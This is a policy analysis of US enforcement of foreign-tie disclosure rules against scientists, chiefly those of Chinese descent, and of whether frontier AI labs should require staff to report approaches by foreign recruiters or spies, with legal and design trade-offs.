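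The Pentagon's audits went beyond disclosure. In August 2026 it ordered 30 universities to examine their partnerships with mostly Chinese institutions, according to ABC News' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). Two months later it announced more than 80 "termination-related actions". *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that these included precautionary breaks with institutions that were not on the Pentagon's list, but *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, counts them all as collaborations with "Chinese entities of concern". The committee's chairman wants a law barring federal research money from supporting work with any listed entity. If disclosing a partnership increasingly means losing it, scientists have more reason to avoid partnerships,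 and a few have more reason to hide them.

### Four prosecutions

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, but most of its academic cases involved neither. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022, published in PNAS in 2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues describe about 150 academic scientists under open investigation and two dozen facing criminal charges, most prominently for not disclosing Chinese ties on grant applications.

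Charles Lieber, a former head of Harvard's chemistry department who is not of Chinese descent, had a contract with a university in Wuhan under a Chinese talent program, which paid him partly in cash. When Defense Department investigators asked, he denied taking part in the program. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of making false statements and of tax and bank-reporting offenses. The judge later sentenced him to the two days he had already served, six months of home confinement and a fine.

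Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, also had a post at a university in Beijing. Prosecutors accused him of hiding it from NASA, which by law may not fund joint work with China. The jury deadlocked, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him on every count because the evidence did not show that he meant to defraud NASA.

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was accused of leaving Chinese positions off an application to the Department of Energy. According to Xie and colleagues, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up after his arrest on 14 January 2021. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after Energy Department officials told them the department had not required him to disclose those positions.

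Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, did not tell his university about a post in Fuzhou. A jury convicted him of wire fraud and making a false statement in April 2022, but the trial judge threw out the fraud convictions. In July 2024 a federal appeals court overturned the false-statement conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the statement could have influenced any funding decision. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy*, a 2026 study of discrimination, describes Tao and Chen as falsely accused. The description fits Chen better, because the appeals court ruled on whether Tao's omission mattered and did not decide whether his form was complete.

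The government fared better in other cases. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to lying to NIH about his Chinese support, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. Four well-known cases can't establish a conviction rate, but they show where the charges were weakest. Lieber had lied directly to investigators, while in the other three cases prosecutors needed to prove what a form required, what the scientist understood, or why the answer mattered.

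The department retired the initiative's name on 23 February 2022. *The China Initiative must end*, an editorial from the same week, criticized officials for speaking of "broadening" the effort and for not closing any of 2,000 open cases. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, said he was seeing a "large uptick" in investigations of people linked to China, most without charges so far (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). A defense lawyer's caseload is weak evidence of a national trend, but there are no published totals to check it against.

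### The NIH investigations

More scientists lost their jobs through NIH's investigations than faced charges. On 20 August 2018 NIH's director, Francis Collins, wrote to American universities asking them to look into undisclosed foreign funding. NIH then contacted universities about particular scientists, mostly over foreign resources missing from their grant paperwork. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* that by July 2021 the disclosed cases involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90 percent concerned China.

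*Science* reported in March 2023 that NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists, and that 103 of them (42 percent) had lost their jobs. A university that receives a letter from NIH raising such concerns has a great deal of NIH funding at stake and can act against a scientist without proving wrongdoing in court. Because these decisions are mostly confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 103 had deceived anyone and how many had made mistakes on a form.

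About four in five of the 246 scientists identified as Asian. That alone does not prove that NIH chose people by ethnicity, since scientists from China are more likely than others to hold posts in China. Among the American life scientists whom Jia and colleagues identified as having Chinese co-authors, about 28 percent had Asian surnames. That gap is large, but writing a paper with someone in China is much more common than drawing a salary there. A proper test would compare scientists of different backgrounds who had not disclosed similar Chinese appointments.

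In 2024 NIH published a matrix explaining how it handles allegations of foreign interference. According to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary in a medical journal, NIH director Monica Bertagnolli acknowledged that Asian colleagues "may feel targeted and alienated" and called this an unintended consequence.

### What scientists of Chinese descent said

Xie and colleagues conducted an online survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They ran it on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to Chen's arrest.

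- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 percent were afraid to do research.
- 65 percent worried about collaborating with China.
- 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.

Of the 445 people who intended to avoid grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms and disclosures, and 66 percent feared that their Chinese collaborations would make them look suspicious. Respondents could give several reasons, and someone who had done nothing wrong could easily have both fears.

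These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-American scientists in general. The survey reached whoever chose to answer, because no national list exists from which to draw a random sample. Xie and colleagues warn that frightened people were probably more likely to take part and that some may have overstated the harm. No comparable survey exists from before 2018. But two other surveys gave similar results, and even if fear were half as common as reported, it would still affect many laboratories.

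Xie and colleagues used the addresses on more than 2.3 million papers to count scientists of Chinese origin who moved back to China. Returns had been rising for years. By 2018, the yearly number of returning junior scientists was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level, depending on the field, and the number of returning experienced scientists was three to four times its earlier level. Returns then rose faster, reaching five to six times the 2005–2010 level by 2021 outside the life sciences. Those who left were still a very small share of the total.

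In the life sciences, where NIH focused its investigations, returns to China by junior scientists slowed, while those by experienced scientists increased after 2019. The investigations may have frightened established grant holders most, but fear does not easily explain the slowdown among junior scientists. A growing population of Chinese scientists in America would also produce more returns each year, even if each scientist were no more willing to leave.

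### What happened to their research

Jia and colleagues avoided the problems of a survey by studying publications. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had collaborated abroad but never with China. If the investigations did harm, the first group should have fallen behind the second after 2018.

This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

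**effect = (China group after − China group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)**

Average citations to a year's papers fell from 384 to 147 in the China group and from 114 to 48 in the comparison group. Most of each decline is an artifact, because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. But the China group's average fell to 38 percent of its earlier level and the comparison group's to 42 percent, leaving the China group about 9 percent lower than if both had fallen by the same proportion. After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues estimate a 10.1 percent loss in citations to biomedical papers. The number of papers fell by only 2.1 percent.

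The two groups had followed similar trends before 2019. Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere, which suggests that the effect spread well beyond the people under suspicion. The China group may have received fewer citations because it did less important work or because other scientists became less willing to cite it, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

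Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one had almost closed their laboratory. Others had stopped working with Chinese partners, though the rules still allowed it, because they worried that a reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. Some lost access to equipment, students or postdocs. Scientists of Chinese heritage felt these effects more acutely than others, though 12 interviews are too few to measure the difference.

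Asian and non-Asian scientists with Chinese co-authors lost about the same share of citations overall, so having worked with China seems to have mattered for both groups. Asian scientists lost more than non-Asian scientists on papers funded by NIH or Chinese sources, but did slightly better on papers without NIH funding.

### Other explanations

The pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation for the decline. China closed its borders in 2020, which hurt scientists who relied on a laboratory there but would not have hurt a comparison group with partners in Germany or Canada in the same way. Jia and colleagues answer that the decline began in 2019 and that removing papers about COVID makes no difference. The early start is evidence against the pandemic explanation, but it is not conclusive, because papers from 2019 were still collecting citations during the pandemic.

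The better evidence comes from comparing fields. Citations fell further in fields that depend more on NIH money, which closed borders would not explain. They also fell further in fields with more US–China collaboration. This second pattern was stronger, but closed borders would explain it as well as fear would.

Visa rules changed in the same years. In May 2020 the Trump administration barred graduate students and researchers with ties to China's military from entering the country, and NSPM-33 later called for closer vetting of visa applicants' research and funding. American scientists with Chinese partners often recruited students through those partners, so the visa rules could have reduced their output even if the disclosure rules deterred no one.

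Chinese recruitment explains some of the departures. Chinese universities were offering more money, prestige and capable assistants every year, and the number of returning scientists was rising long before the Justice Department acted. Everyday hostility in the United States is another factor. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 65 percent named anti-Asian hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe, compared with 67 percent who named government investigations, and 83 percent had experienced insults outside work in the past year. Fear of doing research still predicted thoughts of leaving after Xie and colleagues controlled for the insults. This is a correlation within one survey, though, and generally anxious people may score high on both.

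A decline in NSF applications is sometimes cited as further evidence. Applications from Asian American scientists fell by 28 percent between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17 percent overall. Most of that period came before the China Initiative, so the figures cannot be used to measure its effect.

US–China tensions overall very probably reduced the impact of American scientists who worked with China. There is decent evidence, mainly from the NIH funding pattern and the interviews, that disclosure enforcement caused a good part of this loss. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large that part was, or of how many scientists left because of the enforcement.

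### The case for enforcement

The government has good reason to be concerned about undisclosed foreign support. NSPM-33 notes that some talent programs tell participants not to disclose their participation to American institutions, and Lieber and Zheng both concealed support from a foreign state. Even if nothing is stolen, an agency that does not know about a scientist's second laboratory cannot tell whether another government has also paid for the same work, or whether the scientist has promised the same hours twice.

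Brenna Jenny, a Justice Department official, told Congress that undisclosed foreign funding remains a priority in the department's grant-fraud cases. Civil fraud law may suit many of these cases better than criminal law because it lets the government recover its money without sending anyone to prison.

Honest researchers may also fail to disclose a foreign tie because someone hid it from them. ABC News' *Report finds China-tied entities seeking to hide Beijing's connection* (2026) covers allegations by a research institute at Rutgers University that funders linked to China hid the connection. If the allegations are true, stricter disclosure forms for scientists will still miss some foreign ties.

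The Pentagon's 80 terminations do not show how common concealment is. Universities ended relationships that the government now considers dangerous, but the announcement contains no claim that anyone had hidden them.

### Which features did the damage

No study has tested the features of these rules separately, so any ranking of them by harm rests on indirect evidence. The combination of unclear forms and criminal penalties looks most harmful. Scientists' most common reason for avoiding grants was fear of liability for mistakes. That fear was reasonable, since Chen was prosecuted and faced prison over positions he did not have to list. Disclosure itself does not seem to have been the main problem, because scientists had long disclosed their other grants without a similar reaction.

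According to Ambrose, writing for the American Physical Society, the White House issued guidance in January 2022 to address continued confusion over what researchers must disclose and worries about unfair enforcement. Slides by the law firm Feldesman Tucker Leifer Fidell (2023) quote one of the guidance's stated aims, that government policies should "not fuel xenophobia or prejudice".

Retroactive enforcement probably made the fear worse. Investigators judged old forms by a standard that many universities had not taught and had barely enforced. Being more careful in the future could not protect scientists from problems in forms they had already signed. Chen's case and the NIH letters are consistent with this, but the survey had no separate question about old forms. The newer rules avoid the problem in part by exempting earlier awards, and NSPM-33 directs agencies to give people reasonable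 recourse to correct mistakes.

Selection by ethnicity can explain why so many scientists of Chinese descent felt unsafe or unwelcome, including people with no undisclosed ties. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* notes that most of the academics charged were of Chinese origin. Filling in a form correctly does not remove a scientist's risk of being singled out for ethnicity. Ethnic selection does not account for the whole decline in research, because publication data show that the research of non-Asian scientists with Chinese partners also declined.

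About a hundred scientists lost their jobs after NIH wrote to their employers, roughly four times as many as prosecutors charged. A funder that provides enough money can end a scientist's career by writing to the employer, without a criminal case, and the scientist then has fewer protections than a defendant in court.

The changes of 2025 and 2026 include common forms, which address vagueness in the rules, and protection for earlier awards, which addresses retroactivity. But personal certifications, automated searches for omissions and reports of new investigations make mistakes riskier for scientists. The surveys and publication studies only cover the years up to 2022, so they cannot show which of these changes scientists are responding to now.

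## Whether frontier AI labs should require contact reports

A researcher at a frontier AI lab usually has neither a security clearance nor a federal grant. If a consulting firm offers her $400 for a paper on how labs train large models, no federal rule requires her to tell anyone. SEAD 3 does require reports from lab employees who hold clearances, but the duty depends on the clearance, not on how sensitive their knowledge is. It can therefore cover an engineer who installs a model on a military network but not the researcher who trained it. A lab's most valuable secret is probably its *model weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and these are normally trade secrets, not classified information.

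### Where labs and lawmakers stand in late 2026

AI labs are hiring former counterintelligence staff. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma's *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026). OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. Some of Anthropic's recruits from US intelligence fill "internal risk" roles and monitor the company's own staff, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). A researcher who reports an approach from a recruiter may therefore be reporting it to colleagues of the people who monitor her.

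OpenAI's security briefings have covered Russian attempts to seduce American diplomats, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). This year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave staff advice such as avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. That advice is about avoiding approaches rather than reporting them. No frontier lab appears to have published a rule requiring staff to report contacts, though some may have internal rules.

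The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not include contact reporting. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and report to a board committee, as Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for the controls in place, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The published descriptions of these controls concern the behavior of models, not the people who approach staff. The pledges are voluntary, and a lab could add contact reporting to its own standards.

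Some proposals in Congress come slightly closer to requiring contact reports, but none, as described, would make lab employees report an approach. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) outlines the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which defined a "critical safety incident" to include theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them. That definition would cover a successful theft but not a failed attempt to recruit the thief, and the bill has changed since. An earlier House draft would require studies on the security of weights, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. In August, two senators presented four bills as a defense against Chinese espionage. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reports that the bills would order an annual report on China's AI, give prosecutors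 ten years instead of five to bring export cases, and strengthen the office that enforces export controls.

### Four recent cases

The Times found one case in which a report worked. A woman approached an engineer in Google's AI division at a gym in New York, said she came from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported it to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account. The engineer spoke anonymously, and neither he nor Google has published evidence about her, so outsiders can't tell how sure the team was.

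The case of Linwei Ding, another Google engineer, shows that a disclosure rule does little against someone determined to hide. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure. Prosecutors had alleged in his indictment that he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. They also alleged that a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China, to make him appear to be at work. A rule on foreign business ties would have given Google a simpler reason to dismiss him, but only once it found out about them. The colleague who allegedly scanned the badge was better placed to alert Google, by filing a co-worker report.

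Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He is charged only with intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been convicted. His lawyer wrote that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors said they were still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

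Even if that account is correct, it is unclear whether an approach rule would have covered the contact. Rivals try to hire AI engineers all the time, and a job offer from a wealthy foreigner is not an attempt to get secrets. If staff had to report every job offer, the lab would learn which of them were thinking of leaving. In California, which voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, such a rule would also look like a way to keep them from leaving.

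The fourth case concerns Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips on which most labs train their models. He admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed. US officials believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset. He has told House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy, and China's Foreign Ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Ma reports that Nvidia's board did not think the affair had compromised national security or company secrets.

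Whether he had to report the relationship doesn't depend on whether she was a spy. If he held a clearance and she was a foreign national, SEAD 3 would have required him to disclose a continuing intimate relationship. The published accounts don't appear to establish whether he held a clearance. If he didn't, only Nvidia's rules applied to him, and whether a conflict-of-interest rule covered the relationship would depend on Megaspeed's dealings with Nvidia.

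The case also raises the question of whom a chief executive should report contacts to, since the security team works for him. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says an executive may already be emotionally invested by the time a security professional raises concerns, and recommends giving others a way to intervene. At a lab, that probably means letting the head of security go straight to the board.

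### Five premises

The case for a mandatory rule at labs rests on five claims:

1. Foreign services approach lab staff often.
2. Many of those staff would not report an approach unless they had to.
3. A duty produces more useful reports than an invitation.
4. Somebody can act on the reports.
5. The gain exceeds the cost in hiring and trust.

The conclusion holds only if all five claims are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 percent. The claims are not independent, but the calculation still shows why the conclusion shouldn't be accepted just because each step sounds plausible.

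**How often staff are approached.** According to IANS, someone on Google's security team thinks that suspected honey traps there almost doubled within a year. The estimate came without a total, so the rise could be from three cases to six. Google's new advice may also have made staff notice more, as training does among defense contractors. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and that state-backed actors could put pressure on its staff. But companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, and a fake applicant is not an approach to an employee. Foreign services very probably approach people at the large labs, given what the labs hold, but nobody has published a rate.

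The evidence is mixed on whether lab staff would report contacts without being required to. In the phishing experiments, employees reported fewer than one in ten imitation emails. Lab staff have also had less practice than cleared engineers, who get regular briefings on recruiters. But the Google engineer reported the woman at the gym although no published rule required it. OpenAI staff raised concerns about lax security with top executives and the board for years, according to five people who spoke to Reuters, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organizations in the world. These employees spoke up, so at some labs the problem may lie with the people who receive the warnings. However, criticizing a company's security is easier than admitting to flirting with a possible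 spy, so staff who do the first may not do the second.

Requiring employees to report contacts, rather than inviting them to, spares them from deciding whether a lunch that seemed odd is worth reporting. It also lets them tell a friend that they have to report, as it does for clearance holders. But most recorded incidents went unreported in the Defense Department's own systems despite a written duty. By the reasoning of the threshold model, a penalty hardly matters when an employee can delete a message instead of reporting it and nobody would find out. It matters even less at a lab, because a good AI researcher dismissed by one lab can often find work at another, while a clearance holder who loses the clearance may be shut out of a whole industry.

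No study appears to compare required and voluntary reporting of approaches. A lab with 4,000 staff could run one by requiring half its teams to report approaches, inviting the other half to do so, and sending 1,000 people in each half the same harmless imitation offer. If 15 percent of the required group and 10 percent of the invited group reported it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, although the result would be a little less certain than it looks because people on the same team influence one another.

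**Whether anyone can act on the reports.** For cleared contractors, DCSA can match one company's report with another's. According to IANS, DCSA identified about 2,900 incidents from more than 22,000 suspicious contact reports in fiscal 2025, or about 13 incidents for every 100 reports. These figures are newer than those in the January 2026 edition. DCSA received fewer reports than the year before but identified more incidents from them.

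Labs have no equivalent for their uncleared staff. The same consulting firm could write to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in one week, and each security team would see only one odd message. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) could help. It gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, help with personnel vetting, and technical support like that given to defense contractors. It is unclear whether they will handle reports from ordinary staff.

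Other signs are less encouraging. Six people told the Times that the administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The House draft would extend until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust worries, but it is unclear whether that would cover a suspicious contact such as a man who buys researchers dinner. A large lab can act on its own reports by warning staff and calling the FBI, but nobody yet has the job of combining reports from several labs.

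**Whether the benefit outweighs the harm.** A single theft of weights could give a rival the result of years of work and enormous spending, so preventing one would justify a great many tedious forms. The harm is harder to see, because it consists of people who leave, stop talking to colleagues abroad, or never apply. Fear of disclosure rules probably explains part of the damage to American research with China, and labs recruit from the same population.

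A lab that adopts the rule alone also risks losing researchers, since those who dislike it can move to a competitor. Competitors also get some of the benefit if the lab warns them about a recruiter. Labs therefore have a reason to adopt a rule together. The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, and they could discuss a common rule at those meetings.

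The cost depends enormously on what staff have to report, so the last premise can't be settled for contact reporting in general.

### Four designs compared

Suppose a lab employs 4,000 people, of whom 1,600 are foreign nationals, and each of the 1,600 has 20 close friends and relatives who are also foreign nationals. Under a rule modeled on SEAD 3, they would file 32,000 disclosures in the first year. If one tie in ten changed significantly each year, they would file another 3,200 annually. These figures leave out the foreign ties of the 2,400 Americans, so the total would be higher.

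If recruiters approach one employee in ten each year and all of those employees report it, the lab gets 400 reports of real approaches. The total would be higher, because staff would also report harmless strangers. At DCSA's 13 percent yield, the 400 real approaches would arrive among about 3,000 reports, which is still less than a tenth of the 32,000 disclosures. If the security office spent 20 minutes on each item, the disclosures would take about 10,700 hours, or roughly six people working full time for a year, and the approach reports would take about 1,000 hours.

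| Design | What staff report | Items in the first year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAD 3-style disclosure for all | Every close foreign tie, plus approaches | 32,000 disclosures and 3,000 reports | Falls mostly on foreign-born staff |
| Approach reports only | What a stranger or acquaintance did | 3,000 reports | Misses an employee who is already working for someone |
| Duties tiered by access | Approaches from everyone; some ties from people with access to weights and core secrets | 3,000 reports and up to 1,600 disclosures | Works only if the lab knows who has access |
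| Voluntary line | Whatever staff choose | Unknown, probably well below 3,000 | Leaves the decision to the person with most to fear |

Requiring all employees to disclose their contacts suits a government better than a company. An agency that learns of a clearance holder's new boyfriend can check his name against intelligence files. A lab mostly can't, so it would collect 32,000 names and have little way to tell which of them, if any, worked for a foreign intelligence service. Government help with vetting might change this, but the lab would then be giving federal agencies private information about its employees' families. A researcher from Tehran or Shanghai may well have joined a private company partly to avoid giving the government such information.

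Approach reports avoid most of this because they describe the recruiter. They would have covered the woman at the gym but would not have exposed Ding, whose undeclared companies were his own project.

The tiered design reaches people like Ding a little better. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 employees can copy the weights or see the core training methods, and 80 of them are foreign nationals. Full disclosure from this group would produce 1,600 items. The lab could cut that to a few dozen by asking all 200, whatever their nationality, only about paid work, company ownership, foreign government posts and talent programs. Unlike friendships, these are facts that an investigator can sometimes check in a company register, and lying about them is a clear ground for dismissal.

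Tiered reporting rules work only where access is narrow. If most engineers can see most secrets, most engineers fall into the sensitive tier, and the rules in effect require everyone to report. Anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to five people who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI says its most sensitive work, including the weights, is kept separately under strict access controls. Restricting access also protects against employees who would never file a truthful report. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew this lesson from the Alfozan case. Anthropic already requires more than one employee to authorize access to core datasets, according to The Korea Daily.

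A voluntary reporting line costs the least and frightens the fewest people. Every lab should probably have one, even if it also adopts a duty to report, because no rule can cover every odd event. A voluntary line would have served the Google engineer as well as a duty, but it does the least for an employee who is embarrassed or has already taken money.

### What the law lets a private employer ask

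Defense contractors ask their staff about foreign friends to comply with a federal rule. An AI lab that asked the same questions without such a requirement would have less legal protection.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, except in jobs subject to a national security requirement under a statute or executive order, such as a security clearance. A lab's own policy is not such a requirement. Immigration law also forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship when hiring or firing citizens, refugees and many green-card holders, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Holders of temporary work visas have less protection under that provision, but Title VII still covers them.

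Asking every employee the same questions can still lead to more violations among foreign nationals. Suppose an employee has a 2 percent chance of forgetting to report any one foreign tie. Someone with 20 ties then has a 33 percent chance of missing at least one. If the 1,600 foreign nationals in the example had 20 ties each and the 2,400 Americans had one each, about 530 foreign nationals and 50 Americans would break the rule. An employer that disciplined them all equally would mostly be disciplining foreign nationals.

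Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, and an employer can defend it by showing that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That would be easier to show for a rule covering 200 people with access to weights than for one covering a payroll department. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue.

Companies can break the same laws by following well-meant security advice. According to the Times, some have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. Such a policy would treat employees differently based on sex and marital status, and California bans both.

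Laws on off-duty conduct constrain labs less than employees may expect. New York protects lawful recreation outside work, but not conduct that creates a material conflict with the employer's trade secrets, and in 1995 a state appeals court held that dating is not a protected recreational activity. California lets workers bring claims to the state's labor commissioner if an employer punishes them for lawful off-duty conduct, but courts there have interpreted the provision as enforcing existing rights, not creating new ones. A lab could probably require employees to report someone who asked about model training over lunch, but a requirement to report every lunch would be much harder to defend.

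Privacy law restricts employers more in California, where the state constitution's right to privacy also binds private companies. Courts weigh how serious the intrusion is against the employer's reason for it, so they are more likely to uphold a rule that employees report a stranger's questions than a rule that they report a girlfriend's nationality. State law also treats citizenship and immigration status as sensitive personal information and gives employees a right to see what the company holds about them.

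The file itself would be dangerous. Most of the 32,000 entries would describe people who don't work for the lab and never agreed to appear in it. A list of which AI researchers have parents in which countries would be very useful to a foreign intelligence recruiter. In 2015, the US government discovered that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office, and officials blamed China. A lab could limit the damage from a similar theft by collecting less information.

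The *Becker* ruling gave a defense company absolute protection for reports its contract required. A lab that volunteers a false accusation about an employee to the FBI cannot count on the same protection.

### Journalists, evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

A lab that borrowed SEAD 3's rule on reporting journalists who seek classified information would naturally replace "classified" with "confidential", which would make the rule far broader. The government may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but a company can mark nearly anything confidential, including a memo about a safety test that went badly. Staff would then have to tell their employer whenever a reporter asked them about such information, which would identify potential sources.

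Several laws would limit a lab's contact-reporting rule. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule prohibits companies from hindering reports of possible securities violations to the agency. In 2015 the commission fined the contractor KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that threatened discipline if they discussed the matter with outsiders without approval. The commission knew of no case in which KBR had used the statement to stop anyone from reporting to it. Federal trade-secret law protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Federal labor law generally protects employees who join together to talk to the press about their working conditions, but it does not protect supervisors.

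Under California's frontier AI law of 2025, labs may not stop employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from taking concerns about catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can deal with the problem. The law does not list journalists or private evaluators among the permitted recipients. A draft bill in the U.S. House would bar labs from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

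A safety researcher who talks to an outside evaluator is thus in the least protected position, and OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 suggest that such contact can put a job at risk. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported.

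Nobody outside can yet say who is right, and no contact-reporting rule appears to have played a part, but the dispute is a good test for any draft rule. An evaluator is an outsider who builds friendly relations with lab staff and asks for information that the public doesn't have. A careless reader could mistake that for elicitation. If a lab copied SEAD 3, an employer in OpenAI's position could point to one conversation with METR that a researcher had failed to report, which is much easier to prove than mishandling of information. The three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A duty to log every conversation with an evaluator would make that worse.

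OpenAI also has a reasonable interest, because a lab can't let each employee decide alone which unreleased results to share outside the company. A clear list of who may discuss what with an evaluator would protect both researchers and the company, but it belongs in the agreement with the evaluator rather than in a rule about espionage.

A narrower rule could require staff to report anyone who seeks non-public technical information or access by offering money or favors, hiding who they are, or applying pressure. It would exempt contact with government agencies, lawyers, unions, journalists and approved evaluators, and forbid the security team from using reports to look for leaks. Staff could not then be dismissed for failing to report a conversation with METR.

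The exemption for journalists leaves a gap, because a spy can pose as a reporter. The wording about money and concealment closes part of it, since employees would still have to report someone who pays for documents or uses a false name. But a patient impostor who asks ordinary questions under a plausible name would go unreported, and a lab that wanted to catch him would have to monitor real reporters as well.
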